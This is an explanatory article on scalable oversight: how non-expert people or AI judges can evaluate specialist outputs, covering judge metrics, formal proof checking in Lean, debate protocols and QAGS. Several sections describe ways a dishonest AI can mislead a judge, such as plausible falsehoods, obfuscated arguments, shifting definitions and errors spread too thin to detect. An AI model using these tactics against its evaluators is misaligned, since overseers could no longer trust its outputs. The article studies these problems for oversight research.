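# Judging expert-level outputs with evaluators that lack domain knowledge

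## What it means to judge work beyond one's own knowledge

Evaluation without domain knowledge means scoring specialist work without knowing the subject, whether the scorer is a person or an AI model. A patient choosing between two surgeons' opinions does it, and so does a juror weighing scientific testimony. The spread of language models, AI systems that produce text on request, has also made it a routine engineering task. Developers need verdicts on very large numbers of answers in medicine, law or chemistry to measure and train their models. The *evaluator* (or *judge*) giving those verdicts is often a non-specialist or another model.

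There are too few specialists to judge all expert-level outputs. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) relied on 12,747 ratings from 29 board-certified physicians to assess 4,249 possible actions in a medical benchmark built on 100 patient cases, and they note that manual review cannot keep pace with new model releases. Even a specialist would struggle with some questions. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used questions about solar cells whose answers can summarise hundreds of measured devices, more than any human reviewer could add up by hand.

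One proposed remedy is to break each evaluation into checks that need no specialist training. The easiest way to see how much these checks might cover is to look at a single answer.

### One answer, taken apart

Suppose a doctor asks a language model how to treat a woman who has pain on urination, and attaches her medical record. The model recommends nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, and makes five claims:

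1. Her symptoms point to a simple bladder infection.
2. A named guideline, which the answer quotes, lists nitrofurantoin as a first choice for that condition.
3. The dose is 100 mg twice a day for five days, so she needs ten capsules.
4. Nothing in her record rules the drug out.
5. She needs no further tests.

The case is invented, but the prescription is one of the sample actions that Wu and colleagues give from their benchmark.

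An intelligent outsider can check a fair amount of a medical answer. She can open the guideline and see whether the quoted sentence is there. She can multiply two by five. If the answer calls the infection simple at the top but mentions a spread to the kidneys further down, she can notice the contradiction. She can also tell whether the answer addresses the doctor's question at all. Given a rival answer, she can find where the two disagree. She can test a single inference when all its premises are on the page. Each of these is a *generic operation*, a check that a capable person can carry out without knowing the subject.

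She would miss other faults. The quotation may be genuine but come from a guideline that is out of date or meant for a different group of patients. To check the fourth claim, she has to know what to search for in the record. Poor kidney function counts against this drug, but she would not recognize a laboratory value that shows it if she had never met the term. Nothing in the text would show her that a test is missing. She also cannot judge how much each claim matters. A pharmacist will fix a wrong capsule count, while a missed kidney infection can put the patient in hospital, yet a tally of "four claims out of five correct" is the same in both cases.

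In medicine, at least, a large share of serious errors seems to come from what an answer leaves out or fails to consider. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) counted 178 failures across 148 patients, and failures to reason about the patient's context outnumbered factual errors by six to one. Checking each stated fact would have missed most of those failures.

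*Domain knowledge* is what a specialist knows about a subject and a capable outsider does not. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the field and a novice cannot establish its truth, and *exoteric* if it lies outside the field and the novice may be able to. On his account, the novice usually lacks some of the expert's premises and is poorly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. The novice also does not know most of the facts that would defeat the argument, and so does not notice the missing test.

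Goldman proposes that novices assess the expert as well as the argument. They can look at how each side fares in a dispute, how many other experts agree, and each expert's credentials, track record, and interests that might bias them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices are unlikely to get far by trying to settle the issue themselves. But credentials and track records are of limited use for scoring a model's outputs, because they support the same degree of trust in every answer from the same source, and the evaluator has to tell that source's good answers from its bad ones.

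Work beyond one's own knowledge is especially hard to judge when the expert's interests differ from one's own. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, illustrated this in a talk on delegating open-ended work. Someone who wears glasses wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery. Many experts, human or machine, could help, but suppose they care only about the score this person gives their answer, whether it determines their pay or serves as a reward signal in training. The results of following their advice may be years away and hard to interpret. The person cannot evaluate their reasoning either, having delegated the question because the experts know more. An expert in that position has no reason to be honest if a plausible falsehood would score as well.

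A person without domain knowledge can open the latest clinical trial and check which factors it mentions, but can't directly judge what to decide in light of them. Stuhlmüller hopes to reach that judgment through a chain of smaller questions that the person can check, a scheme he calls factored evaluation. In the meantime, evaluators may fall back on whatever they can see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat the density of an answer and its number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A model that learns from such scores will learn to write dense answers with many references.

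### Three gaps between evaluator and expert

A judge can be a non-expert in several ways. The judge may lack information, such as the contents of a document that only the expert has read. The judge may lack the background knowledge that training in a field supplies. Or the judge may lack the reasoning ability to follow an argument, even when every premise is stated. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) distinguishes the last two with examples. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice can depend on detailed knowledge of medicine and law, while choosing a chess move or designing the best transit system for a city can require more computation than a person can manage in the time available.

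Experimenters have a good reason to start with missing information, since they can create that gap by hiding a text. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes judges who could read at most 650 characters of a music review, while two experts, one of them trying to deceive, could read all of it. This set-up makes any literate person a non-expert, and the experimenters know the right answer. The rules also forbid false quotations, so the judge can always trust the quoted text.

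The gap is easiest to close when the judge simply hasn't read the text. Once she reads the decisive sentence of a review, she knows as much as the expert on that point. Domain knowledge is harder to supply, because a judge who reads the decisive sentence of a clinical guideline may still not know whether it applies to a particular patient, or which other sentence she should consider with it. If she can't follow the reasoning, more documents won't help. Someone has to break the argument into steps small enough for her to follow, and it may not divide that way.

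Results depend on the kind of gap between the judge and the models being judged. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate made judges more accurate than answering alone. On tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, the advantage was small or absent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported encouraging results from an earlier experiment with a hidden text, but warned that they might not extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion.

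Later work has tried to make the gap more realistic. Stuhlmüller wanted to widen it in stages, from a book the judge has not read, to access to Google, to a field such as physics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong model argue about little-known scientific and technical developments before people with no expertise in them, without hiding any information from those people. This gap includes several abilities, among them persuasiveness, which makes it closer to what worries people about advanced AI. It is also harder to measure precisely. When an article is hidden from the judge, the size of the gap is known, whereas Carro and colleagues have to infer the gap between their debaters and their model judges from benchmark rankings.

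### How researchers mark the evaluators

To score an evaluator, researchers need *ground truth*, a verdict they accept as correct, usually an expert's label or a known answer. They can therefore test these methods only on questions whose answers they already have, even though the methods are meant for questions that nobody can settle independently.

Experts can also disagree about the right label. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. At least one thought the omission mattered in 56.4% of cases, and both did in 28.4%. A non-expert scored against one clinician's labels would lose points for agreeing with the other when the two disagreed.

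With ground truth in hand, the simplest task for a judge is to accept or reject each answer. The usual measures are these:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match ground truth.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right.
- Recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The remainder are false rejections.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.
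- Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is what two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them says yes.
- Youden's J is recall minus the false acceptance rate.

Kappa and J are both 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table applies both measures to 100 answers from a model that is right 75% of the time.

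| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts four in five at random | 60 | 20 | 65% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Can partly tell right from wrong | 54 | 4 | 75% | 93% | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The first judge reaches 75% accuracy without reading anything. This is the *deference baseline*, the accuracy an evaluator would get by always accepting the model's answer, and it equals the model's own accuracy. Chance level, which is 50% with two options, is much easier to beat, so 75% looks impressive by comparison. The third judge is also 75% accurate but far more useful, because someone who keeps only the answers it accepts will be right 93% of the time.

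*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) reports a judge close to the top row. This judge, part of a system that generates test questions, accepted 99.7% of what it reviewed and caught 8.3% of the items that the system's own evaluator had marked as failing.

Accuracy can also mislead when most answers are wrong. In Han and colleagues' study, only 20.4% of the answers were right, so a judge that rejected everything would have been 79.6% accurate. Claude Opus 5.5, working without an answer key, was 84.9% accurate, with a kappa of 0.56. It rejected 30.7% of the right answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. False rejections and false acceptances can also cancel out in an estimate of how many answers are right. When the judge saw retrieved passages from the literature, its verdicts put the share of right answers at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, although it had rejected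 a third of them.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue from cases like these that researchers should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) ÷ 2. Their derivation is short. If a share *x* of a model's answers is right, a judge will report the share

*y* = recall × *x* + false acceptance rate × (1 − *x*).

The measured difference in quality between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. For a true lead of 10 points, the third judge in the table would show a lead of 5.6 points, and the first would show none.

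Unlike J, kappa changes with the share of answers that are correct. The third judge's kappa is 0.46 here, but with the same skill it would be 0.56 if half the answers were right and 0.16 if 95% were. Accuracy also changes with this share, though it is a fair measure when judges compare answers in pairs, because the labels are then balanced by design. J gives the two error rates equal weight, which is a weakness when a wrong acceptance can injure a patient and a wrong rejection only leads to a second look. Readers then need to see both rates.

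The deference baseline matters most when people work with a model's help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave non-specialists two-option questions, mostly in law and medicine, on which a model was right 75% of the time. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model. This was a large gain, but still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. They showed some discernment, moving less towards the model's answer when it was wrong.

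A person working with a model can outscore the model alone without being able to judge answers beyond their own knowledge. Suppose the model is right on 75% of the questions the person can answer and 75% of those they can't. If the person can answer a fifth of the questions and defers to the model on the rest, the pair will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%, even though the person has caught none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of the success in earlier experiments on *sandwiching*, in which non-experts use a model to try to match specialists. They expect the advantage to shrink as models become able to answer the questions their users can answer.

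Some experimental designs obscure how accurate a judge would be by always deferring. In *consultancy*, one expert or model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers often assign that answer at random, so the consultant is right half the time and a judge who always defers scores only 50%. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it chose itself, as a deployed system would, so a judge who always defers scores whatever the model's accuracy is. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In the terms of the table, those judges had a J close to zero, even if the model's accuracy made them look accurate.

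## Why breaking an evaluation into simple checks could work, and where theory says it fails

A judge who can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones may still be able to check pieces of them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work by hand, but a schoolchild can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. A large judgment may also be split into smaller ones that a person can make without being able to assess the whole.

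*AGISF Week 4*, the summary of a 2023 course session on AI safety, describes the strongest version of the idea, in which people who each spend perhaps 15 minutes on one small piece of a problem, without seeing the whole, might together solve tasks far beyond any of them. Its author is doubtful, citing a 1999 online game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs even though grandmasters were coordinating them. But that game tested whether a group can produce good moves, while an evaluator only has to verify work, and the author allows that decomposition may still help with verification.

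### A checker that knows no mathematics

The approach has worked best in formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checking falls to a small program inside it, the *kernel*, which applies a fixed set of rules. As Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, a statement in Lean is a type of object, and to prove the statement is to construct an object of that type. An implication, "if p then q", is the type of functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q. This two-line proof, adapted from the tutorial published by Lean, shows what that means in practice:

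```
theorem t1 (p q : Prop) : p → q → p :=
  fun hp : p => fun hq : q => hp
```

The first line is the theorem: if p is true then, if q is also true, p is true. (If it is raining then, if it is Tuesday, it is raining.) The second line is the proof. It is a function that takes a proof of p, labelled hp, then a proof of q, labelled hq, and returns hp. To check it, the kernel does the following:

1. It records that hp has type p and hq has type q.
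2. It looks up what the function returns, which is hp, and finds type p.
3. It works out that the inner function turns a proof of q into a proof of p, so the inner function has type q → p and the whole has type p → q → p.
4. It compares that type with the one in the first line and accepts the proof, because they match.

If the second line had ended in hq, the kernel would have arrived at p → q → q and rejected the proof. This check doesn't depend on what p and q mean.

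Harder theorems need far larger proofs, and the kernel also has to unfold definitions and carry out calculations, but it follows fixed rules throughout. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, invokes the *de Bruijn criterion*, which says that a reader who wants to believe a result has to trust only the small program that checks the proof, however complicated the search for that proof was. The reader can therefore trust a proof that the kernel accepts even if an untrustworthy AI model wrote it.

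This property was tested publicly in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted it.

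*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the checks as they ran. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Evaluators had reached a reliable verdict even though, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out, nobody had understood the proof.

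### What still needs a mathematician

Lean's kernel settles whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what people meant. The Lean reference manual tells users to keep the two questions apart. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

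That slip does no harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistaken definition that makes a theorem easier than its author intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. As KIberblick notes, Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit his proof.

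The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how much can go unchecked without such preparation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results from an unreleased model. Xena counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily have believed that a computer had checked it.

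Finding such a gap takes someone who can read both the paper and the code, and there can be a lot to read. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of its code are definitions that a reader would have to check to know what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that the code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would most likely have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

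Formal proof therefore saves experts much of the work of checking. A mathematician still has to read the statement and its definitions, but a machine checks the rest, which for the Riemann hypothesis came to 17 million lines. Medical advice can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how to write "the right treatment for this woman" as a formal statement.

### How errors add up

Outside formal mathematics, a person or a model has to judge each step of an argument, and will sometimes get it wrong. Experiments on single steps give some idea of how often, but the effect on a whole argument follows from simple arithmetic. Take an argument of 20 steps and a judge who rejects it if any step seems wrong. If the judge accepts each sound step 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a completely sound argument passes with probability

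0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Now let one of the 20 steps be flawed, and let the judge catch that flaw 70% of the time. The argument passes only if the judge misses the flaw and also accepts the other 19 steps:

0.30 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 11%.

This judge rejects most bad arguments, but also nearly two-thirds of sound ones. The share of sound arguments that pass falls as they get longer, to less than 1% at 100 steps. For the same reason, a 17-million-line proof is possible only with a mechanical checker. A reader who wrongly objected to one sound line in a million would raise about 17 false objections to it.

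Making the judge more lenient does not solve the problem. If the judge overlooks up to two rejected steps, sound arguments pass 92% of the time, but flawed ones pass 81% of the time, because the judge cannot tell a rejection caused by a fatal flaw from a mistaken one.

Voting works much better, provided the judges err independently. When five judges vote on each step and the majority decides, a sound step fails only if at least three of them are wrong, which happens about once in 900 steps. The majority catches the flawed step 84% of the time. The table shows the results for whole arguments and J, the share of sound arguments that pass minus the share of flawed arguments that pass.

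| Judges for each step | Sound arguments that pass | Flawed arguments that pass | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Five, with independent errors | 98% | 16% | 0.82 |
| Eleven, with independent errors | nearly 100% | 8% | 0.92 |
| Five who overlook the same flaws | 98% | 29% | 0.68 |
| Five who make all the same errors | 36% | 11% | 0.25 |

Five judges let through more flawed arguments than one. This is because the single judge often rejected a flawed argument by mistakenly objecting to a sound step, and voting removes these lucky rejections. With eleven judges, the better detection of real flaws more than makes up for the lost rejections.

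The last two rows drop the assumption that judges err independently. In the fourth, the judges still raise false alarms independently, but 30% of flaws are invisible to all of them. A majority misses those flaws every time, whether there are five judges or a hundred. In the fifth, the judges also share their false alarms, so all five give the same verdict. Voting can even lower the detection rate. If each judge independently catches a flaw only 40% of the time, a majority of five catches it 32% of the time.

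AI judges are likely to share errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine plans to have AI systems do AI safety research. They note that copies of a model share weights, training data and a training process, that human reviewers share biases, and that people and models may rely on the same methods and assumptions. Training a model on reviewers' approval will also remove the errors they notice and leave those they miss, so the remaining errors will be harder to catch than average.

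Even mechanical checkers can fail together. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The Lean kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker written independently in a different language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. The kernel never inspected the part of the proof that contained a faulty expression, and a week-old version of nanoda let expressions of that form through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

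Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), by the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, was pessimistic about this episode because Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. An AI system from OpenAI had helped find more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda had caught all of them. A second checker therefore adds protection, but less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest, because someone trying to pass off a false proof can search for one that both checkers accept.

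*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a later safeguard from Lean's developers: con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. A translation into another programming language guards against compiler faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that con-leche was ready just in time for the Riemann proof. This remedy isn't available for human judges or language models, because nobody can prove that they will never accept a false step.

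### Debate, and flaws that nobody can find

Another way to limit the damage is to have the judge look at fewer steps. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems for this purpose in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that each system would expose the other's errors, so that the judge would need to examine only the point on which the systems disagreed.

Suppose one debater reports the wrong result for a calculation of a million steps. The opponent challenges it, and the first debater has to say what the value was at the halfway point. Since the final result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error. The opponent picks a half with an error, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks.

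Irving and colleagues described the gain using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can do only a moderate amount of computation and hears a single argument can reliably answer questions in the class NP, in which a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

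In chess, for example, a proof that White can force a win from a given position would have to cover every reply Black could make at every turn, and it might be too long for anyone to read. But if two perfect players play the position out, the judge only has to recognize checkmate.

A debate between two capable opponents would leave the judge with only one step of the 20-step argument to check. With the same error rates as before, a sound argument would pass 95% of the time instead of 36%, and a flawed one would pass 30% of the time. The 95% figure is somewhat too high, because a dishonest critic would attack the sound step that the judge was most likely to get wrong, and the judge's accuracy on that step could be well below average.

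The theorem needs strong assumptions. The judge must be a fixed procedure that decides the final step correctly, the debaters must have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and every intermediate claim must be short and exact. Claims in ordinary language seldom are, as Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* when they ran debates between people. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". Each part is true on some reading of "between", but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the critic question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later moves and so cannot adjust its definitions to suit them.

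The assumption of unlimited computing power is harder to drop. Brown-Cohen and colleagues weakened it in 2023 with a scheme called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater's work grows only moderately with the length of the full argument, even when the dishonest one can do vastly more. The scheme models human judgment as an *oracle*, a procedure that answers small questions, and the debate consults it only a few times. It defines the right answer to the main question as the one the full argument would reach by consulting the oracle at every step that calls for it. The scheme therefore guarantees that a short debate will match the result of a long series of human judgments. If people consistently misjudge the small questions, the debate will reproduce their mistake.

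According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument with every step spelled out for a human may also be too long for an AI to produce, even if a version that another AI could judge is quite short. A debate could start from the short version, break it into simpler and simpler questions, and follow only one branch. But Barnes and Christiano had discovered a serious weakness in such debates. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it.

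Someone multiplies two secret primes to make a number of about 600 digits. The dishonest debater claims that this number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick standard test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her two claims is false. But neither of them can find the factors, so he has to guess which claim to attack. She splits that range in two, he guesses again, and after about 1,000 rounds they reach a single candidate, which is almost certainly not a factor. The judge confirms this by division, and the dishonest debater wins.

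In this example the honest debater could avoid the problem by presenting the quick test as his own argument, but many false claims have no refutation that short. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which the critic suspects an error but can't find it, because sound arguments may be just as long, and a dishonest critic could defeat any of them by claiming the same suspicion.

An error may also be spread across many parts of an answer. A debater who overstates a country's population by 1% can also overstate the population of each of its thousand districts by 1%. If nobody can estimate a district's population to within 3%, a judge who checks one district won't detect the error.

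Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2025. Their abstract describes obfuscation as a strategy that takes the dishonest debater little computation but forces the honest one to solve an infeasible problem. In their *prover-estimator debate*, the prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability for each part. The prover then has to pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. For the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that each range has a 50% chance of containing no factor, and that the number is certainly not prime. To win, the prover would have to know which estimate is off and in which direction. She has no more idea where the factor is than the estimator does, so the obfuscated argument doesn't help her.

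The guarantee depends on a condition called *stability*, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on very small differences in probability. Honest arguments can fail this test. If a true conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps, and the estimator gives each of them a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion's estimated probability is only 37%. To defend it, the prover would have to persuade the judge, for step after step, that 99.9% should have been 100%. The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments for false conclusions, but some true conclusions may have no argument stable enough to win. How often expert reasoning can be put into a stable form is an empirical question.

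### Small questions that stay hard

All these theorems need someone who can answer the last small question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such a person always exists. They call a task *crisp* if experts reliably agree on what a correct answer is, as with a mathematical proof, and *fuzzy* if its criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to define how a bus looks. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and it took decades of further experiment and theory to overturn this belief.

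Breaking up a fuzzy task can produce parts that are still fuzzy. In safety research, one small question might be how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the behaviour of another. Answering it takes the same kind of judgment as the original task, and a wrong answer can invalidate every conclusion that depends on the experiment.

Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless concede that decomposition helps when people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true in safety research. They suggest testing it on tasks that specialists find easy to judge and outsiders find hard, using the specialists' verdicts as ground truth.

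Because errors accumulate across steps, each step probably needs to be much easier to judge than the whole argument. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of sound arguments when she reads them whole. If she instead checks 20 steps separately, accepts each sound step 95% of the time, and rejects the argument if any step fails, she would accept only about 36% of sound arguments, assuming her errors are independent. To match her original 80%, she would have to accept 98.9% of sound steps. Decomposition could still be worthwhile if it helped her catch many more flaws, or if several independent judges shared the work.

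### Omission, relevance and weight

An outsider reading the invented answer about nitrofurantoin could miss that it left out a test, that a guideline did not apply to the patient, or that one claim mattered more than the rest. Small checks can help her notice some of these things.

A formal proof can't omit a case undetected, because the kernel checks the proof against a statement that specifies what it must cover. A doctor's question doesn't specify what the answer must cover. A specialist can make up for this by writing a checklist, which an outsider uses to mark whether the answer considers fever, pregnancy and kidney function. The checklist then contains the domain knowledge and can be reused for thousands of patients, but it covers only the problems the specialist foresaw.

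Without a checklist, the outsider could go through the patient's record and look up whether each entry rules out the drug. If the record has 200 entries and she wrongly flags 5% of them, she will raise about ten false alarms. She will also miss whatever depends on a combination of entries. The same blood level of creatinine, which doctors use to assess the kidneys, can be normal for a muscular young man and a sign of poor kidney function in a small woman of 85. If she didn't know to consider age, build and creatinine together, she would have to search every group of three entries, and there are more than 1.3 million of them.

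A second model can help by naming what the first left out. If it says "She needs a kidney test before taking this drug," an evaluator without medical knowledge can look that claim up. This works only if the second model knows about the test and has a reason to mention it, and two models with the same training may well leave out the same thing.

Relevance is easier to break into simple checks when a source states the conditions under which it applies. If a guideline covers adult women who are not pregnant and have no fever, an outsider can check each condition against the patient's record. Such checks would be enough for a theorem in Lean, which applies whenever its listed conditions hold. But guidelines leave some exceptions to the reader's training, so a specialist has to judge whether the listed conditions are enough. Breaking that judgment into smaller checks would only help someone who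 already knew which exceptions to consider.

Weight depends on the whole answer, so it is easily lost when people or models work on one piece at a time. *AGISF Week 4* describes an OpenAI system that summarized a book by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. Most of the results were good, but the method could miss the overall plot. An evaluator who checks an answer claim by claim runs the same risk. She might try to recover the weights by making small comparisons, such as whether a wrong capsule count is worse than a missed kidney infection. She can look up the consequences of each, but she can't make the comparison unless she already knows that a kidney infection is possible.

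Combining evidence raises a similar difficulty. An outsider can notice that two guidelines cite the same clinical trial and avoid counting it twice, but other connections are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each indicate that a new AI system is safe. Together, the papers would make a strong case if they were independent, but a much weaker one if all ten relied on the same unproved assumption about how such systems behave. Choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the evaluator would have to trust whoever chose them.

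They add that a group of findings can be dependent even when any two of them are independent. Someone tosses two fair coins, then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. An evaluator who compared three reports related in this way two at a time would find no overlap and count three pieces of evidence where there were only two.

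## Metrics that generate questions and compare answers

Anyone who can read can check some simple claims by looking them up in a source. If a summary says that a bridge opened in 1932, a reader can find the date in the article being summarized. Since 2020, researchers have automated this kind of check with *question-generation metrics*, which write questions about a text, answer them from both the text and its source, and compare the answers. These metrics don't require knowledge of the subject, so their results indicate how much an evaluator can check by reading and matching alone.

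### How QAGS works

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS (pronounced "kags"), which scores a summary against the article it came from. It works in five steps:

1. A language-processing tool picks out ten names and noun phrases from the summary. These are the candidate answers.
2. A question-generation model, trained on questions that people had written about CNN articles, reads the summary and writes about 100 questions that have those phrases as answers.
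3. A filter removes duplicates, questions of one or two words, and questions that a second model cannot answer from the summary. The 20 most probable questions remain.
4. The second model, which does the question answering, answers each question from the summary and again from the article. It can only copy out a phrase or report that there is no answer.
5. The metric compares the two answers to each question and averages the results.

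The comparison uses F1, a measure of shared words:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the first answer + words in the second answer).

Identical answers get 1, and answers with no word in common get 0. For *K* questions, where *sᵢ* is the answer to question *i* from the summary and *dᵢ* the answer from the source document, the score is

QAGS = (1/*K*) × [F1(*s₁*, *d₁*) + … + F1(*s_K*, *d_K*)].

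Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a report of a rugby league match and a summary of that report. In the report, Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin for the first time in his career, and Leeds extended their unbeaten run against Castleford to six matches. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield and states that Hall was "sent to Leeds Rhino" for the first time.

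| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | (no answer) | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

The score is (0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 1/3. A reader who had never heard of a try or a sin-bin could have reached the same verdict. The answers in the last row match partly by luck. An unbeaten run can include draws, so neither text says that Leeds won six matches, but both yield the same phrase.

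QAGS generates its questions from the summary, so it cannot detect what the summary leaves out. One trivial but accurate sentence can get a perfect score, as can a copy of the whole article. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using QAGS alongside other measures.

### How well the scores matched people's judgments

The ground truth for QAGS came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers read each summary next to its article and marked every sentence as consistent or inconsistent, and the majority decided. The workers judged 235 summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a collection in which summaries stay close to the article's wording, and 239 from XSUM, in which a single sentence sums up a BBC article in new words.

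QAGS's correlation with people's judgments was 54.5 on CNN/DailyMail, on a scale where 0 is no correlation and 100 is perfect. The next best metric, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, scored 29.7. On XSUM the figures were 17.5 and 13.2. QAGS therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in people's judgments on CNN/DailyMail and 3% on XSUM (the square of each correlation).

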